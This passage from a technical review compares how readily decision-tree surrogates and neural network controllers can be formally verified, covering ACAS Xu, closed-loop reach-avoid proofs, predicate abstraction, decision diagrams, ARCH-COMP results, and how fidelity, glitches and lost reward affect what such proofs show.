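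With the best method on each side, a single tree is therefore probably still faster to check than a network the size of ACAS Xu's, but the difference has shrunk from hours to a few seconds per rule. That would matter to hardly anyone except people who have to check thousands of rules or who re-check the controller after every round of training. An ensemble can't be checked as quickly as a single tree, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's timings showed that a large one can easily take longer to verify than these networks.

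### How far the ACAS Xu result carries over

ACAS Xu may make the network verifiers look better than they are. Their developers have had the same networks and rules to practise on since 2017, and competitors may adjust their tools' settings for each benchmark. Tuning can't fully explain their results, because NeuralSAT also decided all 186 checks and its developers say it needs no tuning. But it was slower, typically taking about 18 seconds per check and in one case 114.

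Another 2025 benchmark, cersyve, is closer to what a new user would face. It has small networks for control tasks with two to six inputs, and its rules must hold over the entire state space. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN decided all 12 checks, NeuralSAT 10 and PyRAT 8. Some tools can therefore check rules with a very large scope on small networks, but the choice of tool matters more than it did for ACAS Xu.

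Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites existing networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that more of their units can be either on or off within the rule's region, without changing the function they compute. On a mixture of original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN decided 78% of the checks, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 11%. The benchmark also includes image classifiers, so these figures don't measure how much harder the ACAS Xu networks became, but they do show that someone with a different network of 300 units can't count on an answer in seconds.

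Neither of the two original studies counts the time it takes to build the tree. For Pong, VIPER had to play 800 games and fit 80 trees before verification could begin. This work is done once per controller. It is easy to justify if the alternative is hours of verification for every rule, but much harder if a verifier can check the network directly in a few seconds.

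## Do trees also help when the controller runs in a loop with its environment?

Trees can also make closed-loop properties easier to prove, but less reliably than they do for input-output rules. A closed-loop proof has to cover the environment's dynamics as well as the controller, and replacing the network with trees doesn't make those dynamics any simpler.

In this example, the two-leaf tree that makes the car brake at distances up to 20 decides every half second. The car starts at a distance between 25 and 27 and a speed between 10 and 12. All these states lead to the coasting leaf, so checking the first decision takes one comparison. But a faster car covers more ground while it coasts, so after half a second the distance has shrunk by 5 at speed 10 and by 6 at speed 12. The box of start states has become a parallelogram with corners at (d, v) = (20, 10), (22, 10), (21, 12) and (19, 12).

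The tree's threshold at 20 cuts through this parallelogram, so the verifier has to follow one set of braking states and one set of coasting states. If it encloses the parallelogram in a box before splitting it, the braking set covers distances from 19 to 20 and speeds from 10 to 12. The braking states the car can reach form a triangle with half that area. The verifier carries the unreachable states into the next step, where it can add more in the same way.

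*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) points out that such errors accumulate, especially when the action changes often. The number of sets can also grow exponentially. A tree with ℓ leaves can split each set into ℓ parts at every decision, which gives up to ℓ^k sets after k decisions.

### How hard is the problem in theory?

Schilling and colleagues study the reach-avoid problem, which is to decide whether every run reaches a goal set within a time limit without entering an error set on the way. They show that this problem is hard even for a single tree and a simple environment where each action always adds the same amounts to the state variables.

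Without a time limit, the reach-avoid problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. The proof uses a tree and three state variables to simulate a program. Two variables are counters, and the third holds the program's current line number. The tree tests the line number to select a leaf, whose action adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it or moves to another line. The tree can also test whether a counter is zero, which allows conditional jumps. Programs with two counters can carry out any computation, so an algorithm for the reach-avoid problem could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which is impossible.

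With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that a computer can solve it with memory polynomial in the input size and that it is as hard as any other problem solvable this way. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Polynomial memory is enough because a program can guess a start state and simulate the run, storing only the current state and a step counter. The run may be extremely long, since a limit of a trillion steps takes only about 40 binary digits to write down.

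Closed-loop verification is much harder than checking input-output rules, which a verifier can do on a single tree in one pass through the leaves. In the worst case, the closed-loop problem is undecidable even with only three state variables. This is also true for neural controllers, since Schilling and colleagues note that they can simulate arbitrary computations too. Any advantage of trees in the closed loop must therefore come from the systems people want to verify in practice.

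### Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues handled the unlimited time horizon in toy Pong by proving a property that can be applied repeatedly. The game has a single paddle at the bottom of the screen and walls on the other three sides. Its state is the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The screen is 20 units high and the ball's vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step, so the ball needs at most 40 steps to go down and come back up. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies from its new position, so the tree never loses.

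The tree's action is constant in each leaf and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so the state space divides into regions where the next state is a linear function of the current one. Forty steps of the game therefore become a long formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, then searches for a run that breaks the property.

The tree had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests, but Z3 found a run in which it lost. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined the losing run and found a region where the tree's action was clearly poor, so they added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also worked, although this changes the game rather than the controller. With either repair, Z3 proved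 that the tree never loses, and every check took less than 5 seconds. The original network did not lose in the run Z3 found, but the researchers could not tell whether it lost in others.

The first repair shows a practical advantage of trees. Adding a test at the top changes the action in only one region, whereas adjusting a network's weights can also change its behaviour in states far from that region.

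The cart-pole proof is much weaker. The controller had to move the cart to the right without letting the pole fall, and a tree with one test and two leaves got a perfect score. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, but a full test run lasted 200. Bastani and colleagues also replaced the pole's equations of motion with a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

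They also tried to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its target from any nearby state. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. They therefore trained another three-node tree on a classical controller. Each leaf of this tree contains a linear formula instead of a fixed action. Only one leaf applies near the upright position, so the proof could use a standard method from control theory for a single formula. The method is to find a function that is positive everywhere except at the target and decreases along every run. Proving stability this way took 3.9 seconds for all states in which every variable is within 0.03 of the target, again using an approximation of the dynamics.

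### Following sets of states in continuous time

The Pong and cart-pole checks treat time as a series of separate steps. A real machine keeps moving between decisions, so a drone could leave its permitted corridor and return before the next check. Schilling and colleagues describe their method as the first to verify tree controllers directly in continuous time. It works as follows:

1. Start with the set of permitted start states.
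2. Pass the set down the tree. If the whole set lies on one side of a test's threshold, follow only that branch. Otherwise, split the set and enclose each part in a box.
3. For each part, keep the leaf's action fixed until the next decision. Compute one region that contains every state the system can pass through in that time, and another that contains every state it can be in at the end.
4. Check the first region against the error set, then return to step 2 with the second region.

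The regions are Taylor models, each made of a polynomial and an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. They can slant and bend with the dynamics, so they fit the reachable states more closely than boxes do. Most of the imprecision comes from the boxes in step 2. The verifier can skip the split if all the leaves a set reaches share the same action. Because the regions may be too large, a failed proof may be a false alarm.

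Sometimes the method can also remove the time limit. If every set of states at the start of a control period lies inside sets from earlier periods, the system can't reach any new states and the proof holds forever. This worked for a five-node cart-pole tree, showing that a pole starting at an angle of up to 0.05 radians never tilts beyond 0.06. Unlike the ten-step proof, this result uses the full equations of motion. But it ignores the cart's position, which isn't an input to the tree, so a cart on a real track could still reach the end.

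The largest tree in the experiments had 177 nodes and steered a simulated quadrotor with six state variables along a corridor. Schilling and colleagues give its verification time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. An earlier team had verified the tree's neural teacher on the same task, but had to divide the start states into 16 subsets, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. Even the longer time for the tree is far below the network's total, but the two teams used different tools, so the tree may not account for the whole difference.

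The other trees had at most nine nodes. One controlled an underpowered car in a valley, and the method proved that the car always reaches the top within 132 steps. A preliminary attempt failed on a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down.

According to Schilling and colleagues, the difficulty of verification depends less on the size of the tree than on how often the set of reachable states straddles a boundary between actions. This can put trees at a disadvantage. A network that outputs a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, usually gives similar answers in similar states, so the reachable states tend to stay together, whereas a tree can switch from full left to full right at a threshold. Schilling (2023), in *Verification of AI-controlled systems*, distinguishes the challenge of infinitely many continuous actions in networks from that of finitely many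 discontinuous actions in trees. The disadvantage largely disappears if the network also picks from a short list of actions, because its action then jumps too.

### Grouping states with predicate abstraction

The method for continuous time handles single trees. For ensembles, the main evidence comes from planning problems that move in discrete steps, where a verifier can sort the states into a finite number of groups. Jain and colleagues use a technique called policy predicate abstraction, which three of them had earlier developed for neural controllers. A predicate is a statement that is true or false in each state, such as "d is at most 20". All states that give the same answers to every predicate form one abstract state. The verification then has four steps:

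1. Choose a set of predicates.
2. For each pair of abstract states and each action, ask a solver whether some real state in the first group makes the controller choose that action and can lead to a state in the second group. If so, draw an arrow from the first group to the second.
3. Look for a path of arrows from a start state to an unsafe state that doesn't pass through the goal. If there is none, the controller is safe.
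4. If there is a path, check whether any real run follows it. If one does, the controller is unsafe. If not, add predicates that rule out the path and return to step 2.

Suppose the car starts at distance d = 30 with speed v = 10, decides once a second and brakes at distances up to 20. A first abstraction might divide the states into "far" (above 20), "near" (up to 20) and "crashed". Some far states lead to near ones, and some near states, such as d = 5 and v = 10, lead to a crash because the car needs a distance of 7.5 to stop. The abstraction therefore contains a path from far to near to crashed, but the real car never follows it. The car reaches d = 20 after one second, brakes and stops at d = 12.5.

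Two extra predicates, "v is at most 10" and "d is at least v", remove the false alarm. A far car with a speed of at most 10 is still more than 10 away after a second of coasting, so it satisfies both predicates when it starts to brake. If a braking car satisfies them, it doesn't crash within the next second and still satisfies them when that second ends. No path of arrows now leads from the start to a crash, which proves the car is safe.

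Only the queries in step 2 involve the controller. Jain and colleagues answer them with Veritas, the search tool for extreme outputs, which can check whether an action's score exceeds all the others anywhere in a region. But Veritas accepts only box-shaped regions, and the queries contain conditions that link several variables, such as "the next distance equals the current distance minus the speed".

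They turn these conditions into more trees. They add the variables of the next state as inputs, along with trees that subtract a penalty from the action's score wherever a condition fails. The penalty equals the largest possible difference between two actions' scores, so the action can't be chosen in a state that breaks a condition. For whole-number variables, they add one tree for each combination of values that violates the condition. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition, but the conditions in these problems usually link only a few.

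For real-valued variables, the extra trees penalise any cell between the ensemble's thresholds in which a condition has no solution. This encoding can be inexact when there are several conditions, although Jain and colleagues present it as exact. For instance, y = x and y = x + 0.1 may each have solutions in the same cell, but no point satisfies both. Veritas would then report a state that doesn't exist and add an unnecessary arrow. Such arrows can cause false alarms but can't hide a real danger, so a "safe" verdict remains valid.

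### Tree ensembles against their neural teachers

Jain and colleagues tested the method on ensembles of 5 to 30 trees trained to imitate neural networks. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck, the Airbus logistics problem and steering the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot. In most tasks, the ensembles copied the networks almost perfectly and earned about the same reward.

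The trees were faster to verify than the networks, often by orders of magnitude, except for one boosted ensemble for the delivery task. In several cases, the method proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, while the check of its neural teacher reached the 12-hour limit. When the verifier could determine whether both the best ensemble and its teacher were safe, the ensemble was safe if the teacher was.

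This is the strongest evidence that trees help in the closed loop, because Jain and colleagues used the same method for both kinds of controller and changed only the solver. When they replaced Veritas with Z3 or the mixed-integer solver Gurobi, verifying the same ensembles took at least ten times as long on all but the smallest problems. Tree ensembles are therefore easy to verify only with a tool made for them. The networks also had a specialised solver, Marabou, but it dates from 2019, and a newer one might narrow the gap between networks and trees, as happened with ACAS Xu.

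Jain and colleagues also translated the controllers into the input language of nuXmv, a general tool for verifying hardware and software. For the ensembles, nuXmv did worse on stacking blocks but was sometimes faster on the logistics problem and on a version of the delivery task with an extra input. For the networks, it only found some unsafe runs in the delivery task. Trees thus allow a choice of verification methods that networks hardly allow.

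The Turtlebot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. It measures distances with laser sensors and can turn left, turn right or drive forward. Another team had trained the robot's networks and checked whether they ever drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. One network never does, but another sometimes does. Jain and colleagues extended the question to whole runs that start K steps away from an obstacle.

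Verification time didn't grow with K for the safe network and its tree copies, because the method found the same simple reason for safety at every distance. It did grow with K for the unsafe network and its boosted copy, while the random forest remained quick to verify.

Both tree copies of the unsafe network were safe. In the last step before the wall, the trees turn, whereas the network drives into it. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since the training did not reward the trees for differing from the network. A robot would have to run on the trees to benefit, because the network will still drive it into the wall.

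The proofs for the trees use a simplified model of the robot's surroundings. The real sensor readings change non-linearly, which the method can't represent, so the model allows a range of readings that includes the true ones. This too can cause false alarms but not false proofs.

### Searching with decision diagrams

With abstraction, a verifier can spend a lot of time on false alarms and new predicates. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) avoids both by computing exactly which states the system can reach. The method stores each set of states as a binary decision diagram, which can be small even when the set is enormous. These diagrams are like the ones in XCount, but they test the binary digits of the state variables and end in "yes" or "no".

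The search starts with the diagram of all start states. In each round, it stops and returns "unsafe" if the current set contains an unsafe state. Otherwise, it removes the goal states and divides the rest according to the ensemble's action in each state. It then applies each action to all states in its part at once and combines the results into the next set. When a round produces no change, the controller is safe.

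Dividing the states by action requires a diagram, for each action, of the states where the ensemble picks it. Schubert and Höller tried two ways of building these diagrams in advance. One goes through the leaf combinations much as VoTE does, and stops early if the remaining trees can't change which action wins. The other converts every tree into a diagram that ends in a list of action scores and adds the diagrams together. Either way, building the diagrams for the entire state space usually took far longer than the search. So they developed an incremental version of the second method, which builds the diagrams only for the states in the current round.

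They compared these methods with policy predicate abstraction on 30 ensembles from Jain and colleagues' experiments, again with a 12-hour limit. The table shows some harder cases, with a dash where a method ran out of time or memory. The column for regions built in advance shows the fastest variant. Some of the block-stacking ensembles also received action costs as inputs.

| Task and ensemble | Trees | Maximum depth | Incremental search | Regions built in advance | Predicate abstraction |
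|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, boosted, with costs | 20 | 8 | 138 s | – | 3,153 s |
| 6 blocks, forest, with costs | 10 | 10 | 12 s | 430 s | 2,118 s |
| 8 blocks, boosted, no costs | 30 | 8 | 1,459 s | – | 12,140 s |
| 8 blocks, forest, with costs | 5 | 6 | 10 s | 8 s | – |
| 8 blocks, forest, no costs | 30 | 15 | – | 4,339 s | – |
| Delivery, forest | 20 | 15 | – | 3,472 s | – |
| 8 blocks, boosted, with costs | 20 | 8 | – | – | – |

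The incremental search was 23 times faster than predicate abstraction on the first problem and about 177 times faster on the second. On the smallest problems, both methods finished within seconds. The incremental search solved 27 of the 30 problems and predicate abstraction solved 26, so the main gain was in speed.

Two of the three problems the incremental search failed to solve involved forests with a maximum depth of 15. It probably failed because large, deep forests produce a huge number of different score totals, and the diagram needs a separate end point for each. Going through the leaf combinations avoids this and solved both problems in about an hour. No method solved the third problem, and the incremental search showed only that it has no unsafe run of 28 steps or fewer.

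These decision diagrams need variables with a limited number of whole-number values, so the method doesn't apply to the Turtlebot or other continuous systems. Schubert and Höller also didn't run any neural networks, so their results increase the advantage of trees over neural networks only indirectly, by improving on the method previously used to verify both.

### How well can verifiers now handle networks in the loop?

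The neural-controller category of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, is the closest thing to a standard test for continuous systems. The tools in this category work much like the continuous-time method for trees. They compute a set that contains every possible output of the network, pass it to the equations of motion, and repeat.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of five tools on 12 benchmarks. One tool, CORA, attempted 23 checks. It proved the property in 14, found a violation in seven and left two undecided. Nineteen of the checks took less than 10 seconds. The next table gives a few examples.

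| Task | Network | CORA's result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from the car ahead | 5 layers of 20 units | proved | 3.1 s |
| Steering a simple car to a target | 1 layer of 500 units | proved | 8.1 s |
| Stabilising a quadrotor's altitude | 3 layers of 64 units | proved | 30.4 s |
| Navigating around an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 units | proved | 423.5 s |
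| Navigating around an obstacle, robust training | 2 layers of 64 units | proved | 2.0 s |
| Docking a spacecraft | 2 layers of 256 units | undecided | 100.1 s |

This quadrotor model has twelve state variables, twice as many as the one that Schilling and colleagues verified with a tree, and CORA still needed only half a minute. These times leave much less reason to expect a large gain from trees on continuous systems with small networks, though they don't show that networks are easier to verify, because the tasks and computers differ.

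The two navigation networks have the same size and task. The second was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, which made its proof more than 200 times faster. Anyone who can retrain the controller can therefore make it easier to verify without replacing it with trees.

These proofs cover only short runs, of one to 20 seconds, and most of the start sets are small. The simple car, for example, has to start within a square 0.05 units wide. CORA proved the cart-pole property only after the starting ranges of all four state variables were cut to 40% of their original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original start set. That property was much stricter than the one for the five-node tree, because the pole had to be almost perfectly still in the middle of the track after eight seconds.

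In the docking task, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's estimate of the reachable states grew too large to be useful. The same could easily happen with a tree controller, because errors of this kind accumulate through the dynamics whatever the controller is.

The 2026 competition used the same 12 benchmarks, and four tools took part. One, CROWN-Reach, extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, mention notable speedups on some benchmarks for another tool, JuliaReach, but still call reasoning about networks inside physical systems a key challenge. In one benchmark, an aircraft collision avoidance system, the environment moves in discrete steps and the networks pick from a list of actions. CORA settled each of the eight checks on this system in less than 0.2 seconds in 2025, but the state has only four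 variables and the runs last ten steps. The benchmarks do not include the block-stacking and logistics problems, on which tree ensembles have shown their clearest advantage.

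## What behaviour is lost when trees replace the network?

When trees replace the network, they control the machine but only approximate the network's behaviour. The damage depends on where the two differ, which depends largely on the shape of the trees' decision boundaries.

### Steps in place of a slope

The braking network switches between coasting and braking along the line v = d/2. The two-tree surrogate from the verification example brakes in two rectangles instead:

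- d below 8 and v from 4 to 20, an area of 8 × 16 = 128
- d from 8 up to 24 and v from 12 to 20, an area of 16 × 8 = 128

Both rectangles lie above the line, so the network brakes there too. But the network brakes on 400 of the 800 units of area, and the trees brake on only 256. They disagree only on the other 144, where the trees fail to brake, so fidelity is 656/800, or 82%, under a uniform distribution.

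The 144 units form three triangles between the line and the steps, with areas of 16, 64 and 64. Smaller steps shrink the triangles, but slowly. If the trees divide each input into m equal intervals and keep all their steps on the braking side of the line, the triangles' total area is 400/m. A fidelity of 99% requires 50 intervals per input, and 99.9% requires 500. With more inputs, the boundary becomes a surface, and the number of grid cells it crosses grows much faster. With 50 intervals on each of five inputs, a slanted boundary can cross millions of cells.

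Trained networks do have slanted boundaries. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows them for a network that plays Pong. Such boundaries are expected because the right action in a control task often depends on a combination of inputs, such as how far away something is and how fast it is approaching.

The problem disappears when the inputs are categories, such as whether a door is open, because one threshold separates two categories exactly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes tree models as best suited to tasks of this kind. The trees that Marton and colleagues trained directly from reward outperformed neural networks on these tasks. Whole-number inputs may also help explain why ensembles copied their teachers almost perfectly in planning problems such as block stacking.

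### How many boxes does a smooth function need?

The same geometry applies when the trees copy a number, such as a steering angle or an action's score. Suppose there are d inputs, each running from 0 to 1, and that changing every input by at most h changes the output by at most L·h. The number L is called the Lipschitz constant. If a tree gives every state in a box with sides of length h the output at the box's centre, the error is at most L·h/2. Keeping the error within e therefore requires sides of 2e/L, and filling the whole input space takes

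(L/2e)^d

boxes. For L = 10, e = 0.1 and five inputs, that is 50^5, or 312.5 million.

Even simple functions can need this many. The function 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅) has L = 10. Its value varies across a box by twice the sum of the box's side lengths, so these can add up to at most 0.1. The largest such box has five sides of 0.02, and a single tree would need 312.5 million of them, one per leaf, to fill the space.

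An ensemble with one 50-leaf tree per input can do the same job with 250 leaves, because each tree's error is at most 0.02. The 312.5 million boxes still exist as combinations of leaves, one from each tree.

This ensemble would be easy to verify despite its size. No two of its trees use the same input, so adding up each tree's largest leaf gives the true maximum. This no longer works when inputs interact, for example when the effect of speed depends on distance, because the trees then share inputs and the verifier has to search through combinations of leaves. An ensemble can save an enormous number of leaves, but longer verification may offset much of that saving.

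The trade-off is milder with single trees, but returns still diminish as the trees get deeper. For Farooq and Iqbal's drone controllers, increasing the depth from 15 to 20 raised fidelity by only 0.4 percentage points but increased verification time by 71%.

### A small disagreement in the wrong place

Every moving car that the two-tree surrogate controls hits the obstacle, even though the surrogate has 82% fidelity to the network.

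This comparison assumes that the car keeps its speed while coasting, brakes at a constant rate and needs a distance of 30 to stop from speed 20, and that the controller decides continuously. If the car starts in a state where the network coasts, it never hits the obstacle under the network's control. This is because the network starts braking when the distance has fallen to 2v, where v is the car's speed, and the car needs at most 1.5v to stop. The trees never brake at speeds below 4, so they can slow the car to just under 4 but can't stop it.

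The car would crash even without most of this disagreement. Suppose the trees matched the network everywhere except in the smallest triangle, where the speed is below 4. They would disagree on 16 of the 800 units, for a fidelity of 98%. The car would follow the network's line down to a distance of 8 and a speed of 4, then coast into the obstacle. If the trees instead disagreed on 16 units by braking a little early, the fidelity would also be 98%, but the disagreement would do no harm.

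Experiments also show that a model with higher fidelity can earn less reward. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) fitted several kinds of simple model to the same neural controllers. On a lunar-landing task, a decision tree chose the same action as one of the networks in 78.0% of states but earned 45.6% of that network's reward. Logistic regression, which scores each action with a weighted sum of the inputs, agreed with the same network in 73.0% of states but earned 198.4% of its reward. The network was weak, so a different action was sometimes better.

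An average reward can also hide a loss of safety. In Ringer and Tokic's experiments, a network balancing a pole on a cart scored the maximum of 500 in every run, while the tree that copied it averaged 488. The difference is only 2.4%, but it means that some of the tree's runs ended early, so the tree is not an adequate substitute where a fall is unacceptable.

A single leaf may matter a great deal. When Ringer and Tokic pruned a tree for lunar landing from 32 leaves to 31, its average reward fell from 206 to 168. The results varied so much from run to run that chance may account for part of the drop, but Ringer and Tokic note that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for a high reward.

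Disagreements can also be relatively harmless. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of the disagreements between their trees and networks occurred when another drone was within two grid cells, where a wrong move could cause a collision. Another 68% occurred in crowded areas, with at least three other drones in communication range. Teamwork seems to have suffered most. In the model built from the trees, the team captured all its targets in 43.8% of runs, compared with 48.2% for the networks.

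### Jumps between neighbouring states

An ensemble's output can jump at a threshold, but so can a network's choice from a list of actions. An output that jumps one way and then straight back is more worrying.

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) defines a glitch as three inputs that differ in only one coordinate, where the output for the middle input is lower than both others or higher than both. For example, a college admissions model might reject students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. The magnitude of the glitch is the smaller of the two jumps in output divided by the distance between the outer inputs.

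The braking ensemble would have a glitch if a third tree added 2 to the score at distances of 16 or more. At speed 10, the car would brake at distances from 16 up to 24, coast from 8 up to 16, and brake again below 8. The score jumps by 2 at each of the two thresholds, which are 8 apart, so the glitch's magnitude is about 0.25. If the thresholds were 0.1 apart, it would be about 20.

A function with Lipschitz constant L can't have a glitch of magnitude greater than L/2. An ensemble has no such limit, because two of its thresholds can be arbitrarily close together. A single tree can have a glitch if it tests the same input twice, although Chandra and colleagues state that a glitch always involves thresholds in two different trees.

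Almost every ensemble examined had glitches. In a model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

An ordinary robustness check is a poor way to find such faults, because it also reports every legitimate boundary. For one model, the check reported 392 violations around the test samples, 389 of them near real changes in the training labels. The search for glitches around the same samples found 23.

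Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. In practice, Chandra and colleagues' tool, which uses a mixed-integer solver, could usually search ensembles of up to 1,000 trees and depth 8 within about an hour and a half. Someone who deploys a tree ensemble can therefore check it for glitches and violations of the safety rules.

These ensembles were ordinary prediction models, so the results don't show how common glitches are in copies of neural controllers. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches come from gaps in the training data. If so, surrogates may have fewer, because the original network can label as many training states as needed. The network may also have glitches, which a faithful copy would reproduce.

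### Images, memory and continuous actions

Trees are badly suited to raw images. The networks that Qian and colleagues trained on Atari games take in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Splitting on one pixel's value reveals little about where the ball or a ghost is, and the useful pixels change whenever the object moves.

Researchers usually avoid the problem by giving the tree a simpler input than the image. Bastani and colleagues did this for Pong, and *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) used versions of Atari games that describe the objects on the screen. The controller still needs a separate program to extract that input from the image, and a proof about the tree doesn't cover that program.

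Qian and colleagues kept the part of the network that processes the image and fitted their trees to the 16 numbers it produces. The trees matched the rewards of two networks almost exactly in *Ms. Pac-Man* and earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the networks' rewards in *Road Runner*. But the controller still contains much of the original network. The 16 numbers also have no obvious meaning, so it would be hard even to write a rule such as "never move towards a ghost" as a range of inputs to the tree.

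A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, but a tree's output depends only on its current inputs. A tree ensemble that replaces a recurrent controller therefore needs past states as extra inputs. If the controller takes five measurements at each step and needs the last three states as well as the current one, the ensemble has 20 inputs. The bound on the number of feasible leaf combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so even a short memory can make an ensemble much harder to verify.

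Farooq and Iqbal's drones needed little memory of earlier steps. The inputs added to the trees included the rewards from the last five steps and the variety of the last five moves. Such inputs made up less than 5% of the trees' tests, and the extra variables enlarged the state space by less than 12%.

Their drones also sent each other messages, and the form of the messages made more difference. When the networks chose each message from a fixed list of 128, the trees reached a fidelity of 97.9%. For two other kinds of network, which exchanged lists of real numbers, fidelity was 86.3% and 84.7%, and verification took about three hours instead of 52 minutes. Trees trained on the raw numbers reached only about 85%, so grouping the real-valued messages into categories wasn't the main cause of the loss.

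A tree with constant leaves can output only as many different actions as it has leaves, so when actions are continuous, it has to replace smooth corrections with jumps. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, copied a pole-balancing network with a tree of depth 7. The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs. But the network held the pole almost still, whereas the tree kept switching the direction of the force, and the pole swung back and forth. Such rapid switching can wear out the motor in a real machine. The score didn't reflect this difference in behaviour because the task gives one point for every step the pole stays up.

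Putting a linear formula in each leaf instead of a constant reduces the problem. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) reports that, with such leaves, tasks with continuous actions were easier than tasks with a fixed list of actions. These leaves are still easy to check. When each input has its own range, a linear formula reaches its extremes at the corners of the resulting box, so the verifier can pick the worst end of each range separately.

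Linear pieces aren't always enough to match the network, however. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divided the state space into regions with slanted boundaries and fitted a linear controller in each. On a hill-climbing task with a car, a controller with about six regions earned 90.8 points, compared with the network's 93.7. On a two-legged walking task with 24 inputs, one with about 117 regions earned 226 points, compared with the network's 313. A variant that placed its regions at random used about three times as many and earned 195, so extra regions don't help much if they are in the wrong places.

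### How much reward do trees lose in practice?

Ringer and Tokic tested single trees with up to 1,024 leaves on ten control tasks, and the results are fairly clear. The table shows average rewards for eight of the tasks.

| Task | Inputs | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill, fixed list of actions | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 3 | −174 | −207 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
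| Two-link swing-up (Acrobot) | 6 | −84 | −86 |
| Lunar landing, fixed list of actions | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Swimming robot | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

On most of the tasks with up to eight inputs, the trees earned nearly as much reward as the networks, and in lunar landing the tree earned much more. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the lunar landing network had overfitted and that simplifying it helped. On the two tasks with 17 inputs, the trees earned only 56% and 46% of the networks' rewards.

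Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot with six continuous outputs, one for each joint. Bastani and colleagues had copied a network for the same task much more successfully. Their tree scored 4,014 points, compared with 4,189 for the network, but it needed 9,757 nodes. About 4,900 of those were leaves, almost five times Ringer and Tokic's limit. This supports Ringer and Tokic's suggestion that the limit made their trees perform worse.

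Size may not be the whole explanation, because the teachers differed too. Ringer and Tokic's tree earned more reward than both Bastani and colleagues' tree and the network that tree copied. Ringer and Tokic's faster network may be harder to copy, in which case the percentage of the teacher's reward that a tree earns depends as much on the teacher as on the tree.

Kohler and colleagues made the largest comparison, fitting about 40,000 small controllers to existing networks. The copies almost always matched the networks on classic control tasks such as cart-pole, but on average they did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. No copy solved *Seaquest*, an Atari game with 180 inputs and 18 actions. The averages include linear controllers and small neural networks as well as trees, and the trees had at most 128 nodes. On the Atari games, trees tended to do better than the other kinds of copy,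 so part of the loss comes from using a small model of any kind.

Advocates of tree controllers can point out that trees have matched their teachers in most of the tasks where researchers have completed closed-loop proofs, including toy Pong, cart-pole and block stacking. Sceptics can reply that those tasks are easy, and that trees lose a lot of performance on harder ones, where a neural network is most useful.

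Both are right about the evidence, and the cause is the same. Having few inputs limits both the number of boxes needed to copy a function and the number of leaf combinations a verifier may have to check. For many tasks on which trees perform badly, a complete proof about an accurate tree ensemble would therefore also be infeasible.

Half-cheetah is an exception. A verifier could check an input-output rule on Bastani and colleagues' tree in one pass through its leaves, so a tree can be both accurate and easy to verify, at least for that kind of rule. Proving that the robot never falls would be harder. Bastani and colleagues report no such proof, and their tree is far larger than any that Schilling and colleagues verified in continuous time.

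## Does a proof about the trees say anything about the network?

If the network stays in control of the machine, a proof that the trees satisfy a rule doesn't show that the network does. The trees may satisfy a rule that the network breaks, or the reverse. High fidelity makes the states that cause these errors rarer, but it can't rule the errors out.

### Why fidelity doesn't settle the question

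There are four possible outcomes:

| | Network satisfies the rule | Network breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trees satisfy the rule | correct verdict | false assurance |
| Trees break the rule | false alarm | correct verdict, but perhaps for the wrong states |

Fidelity is an average over many states, but a controller breaks a rule if it fails in even one. At 99.9% fidelity under a uniform distribution, the braking network and its trees would disagree on 0.8 of the 800 units of area. If all of that area lay at distances above 10, it would not affect R1, and the two verdicts would match. If some of it lay in R1's region, either controller could be the one that coasts there. Any fidelity below 100% therefore leaves all four outcomes possible.

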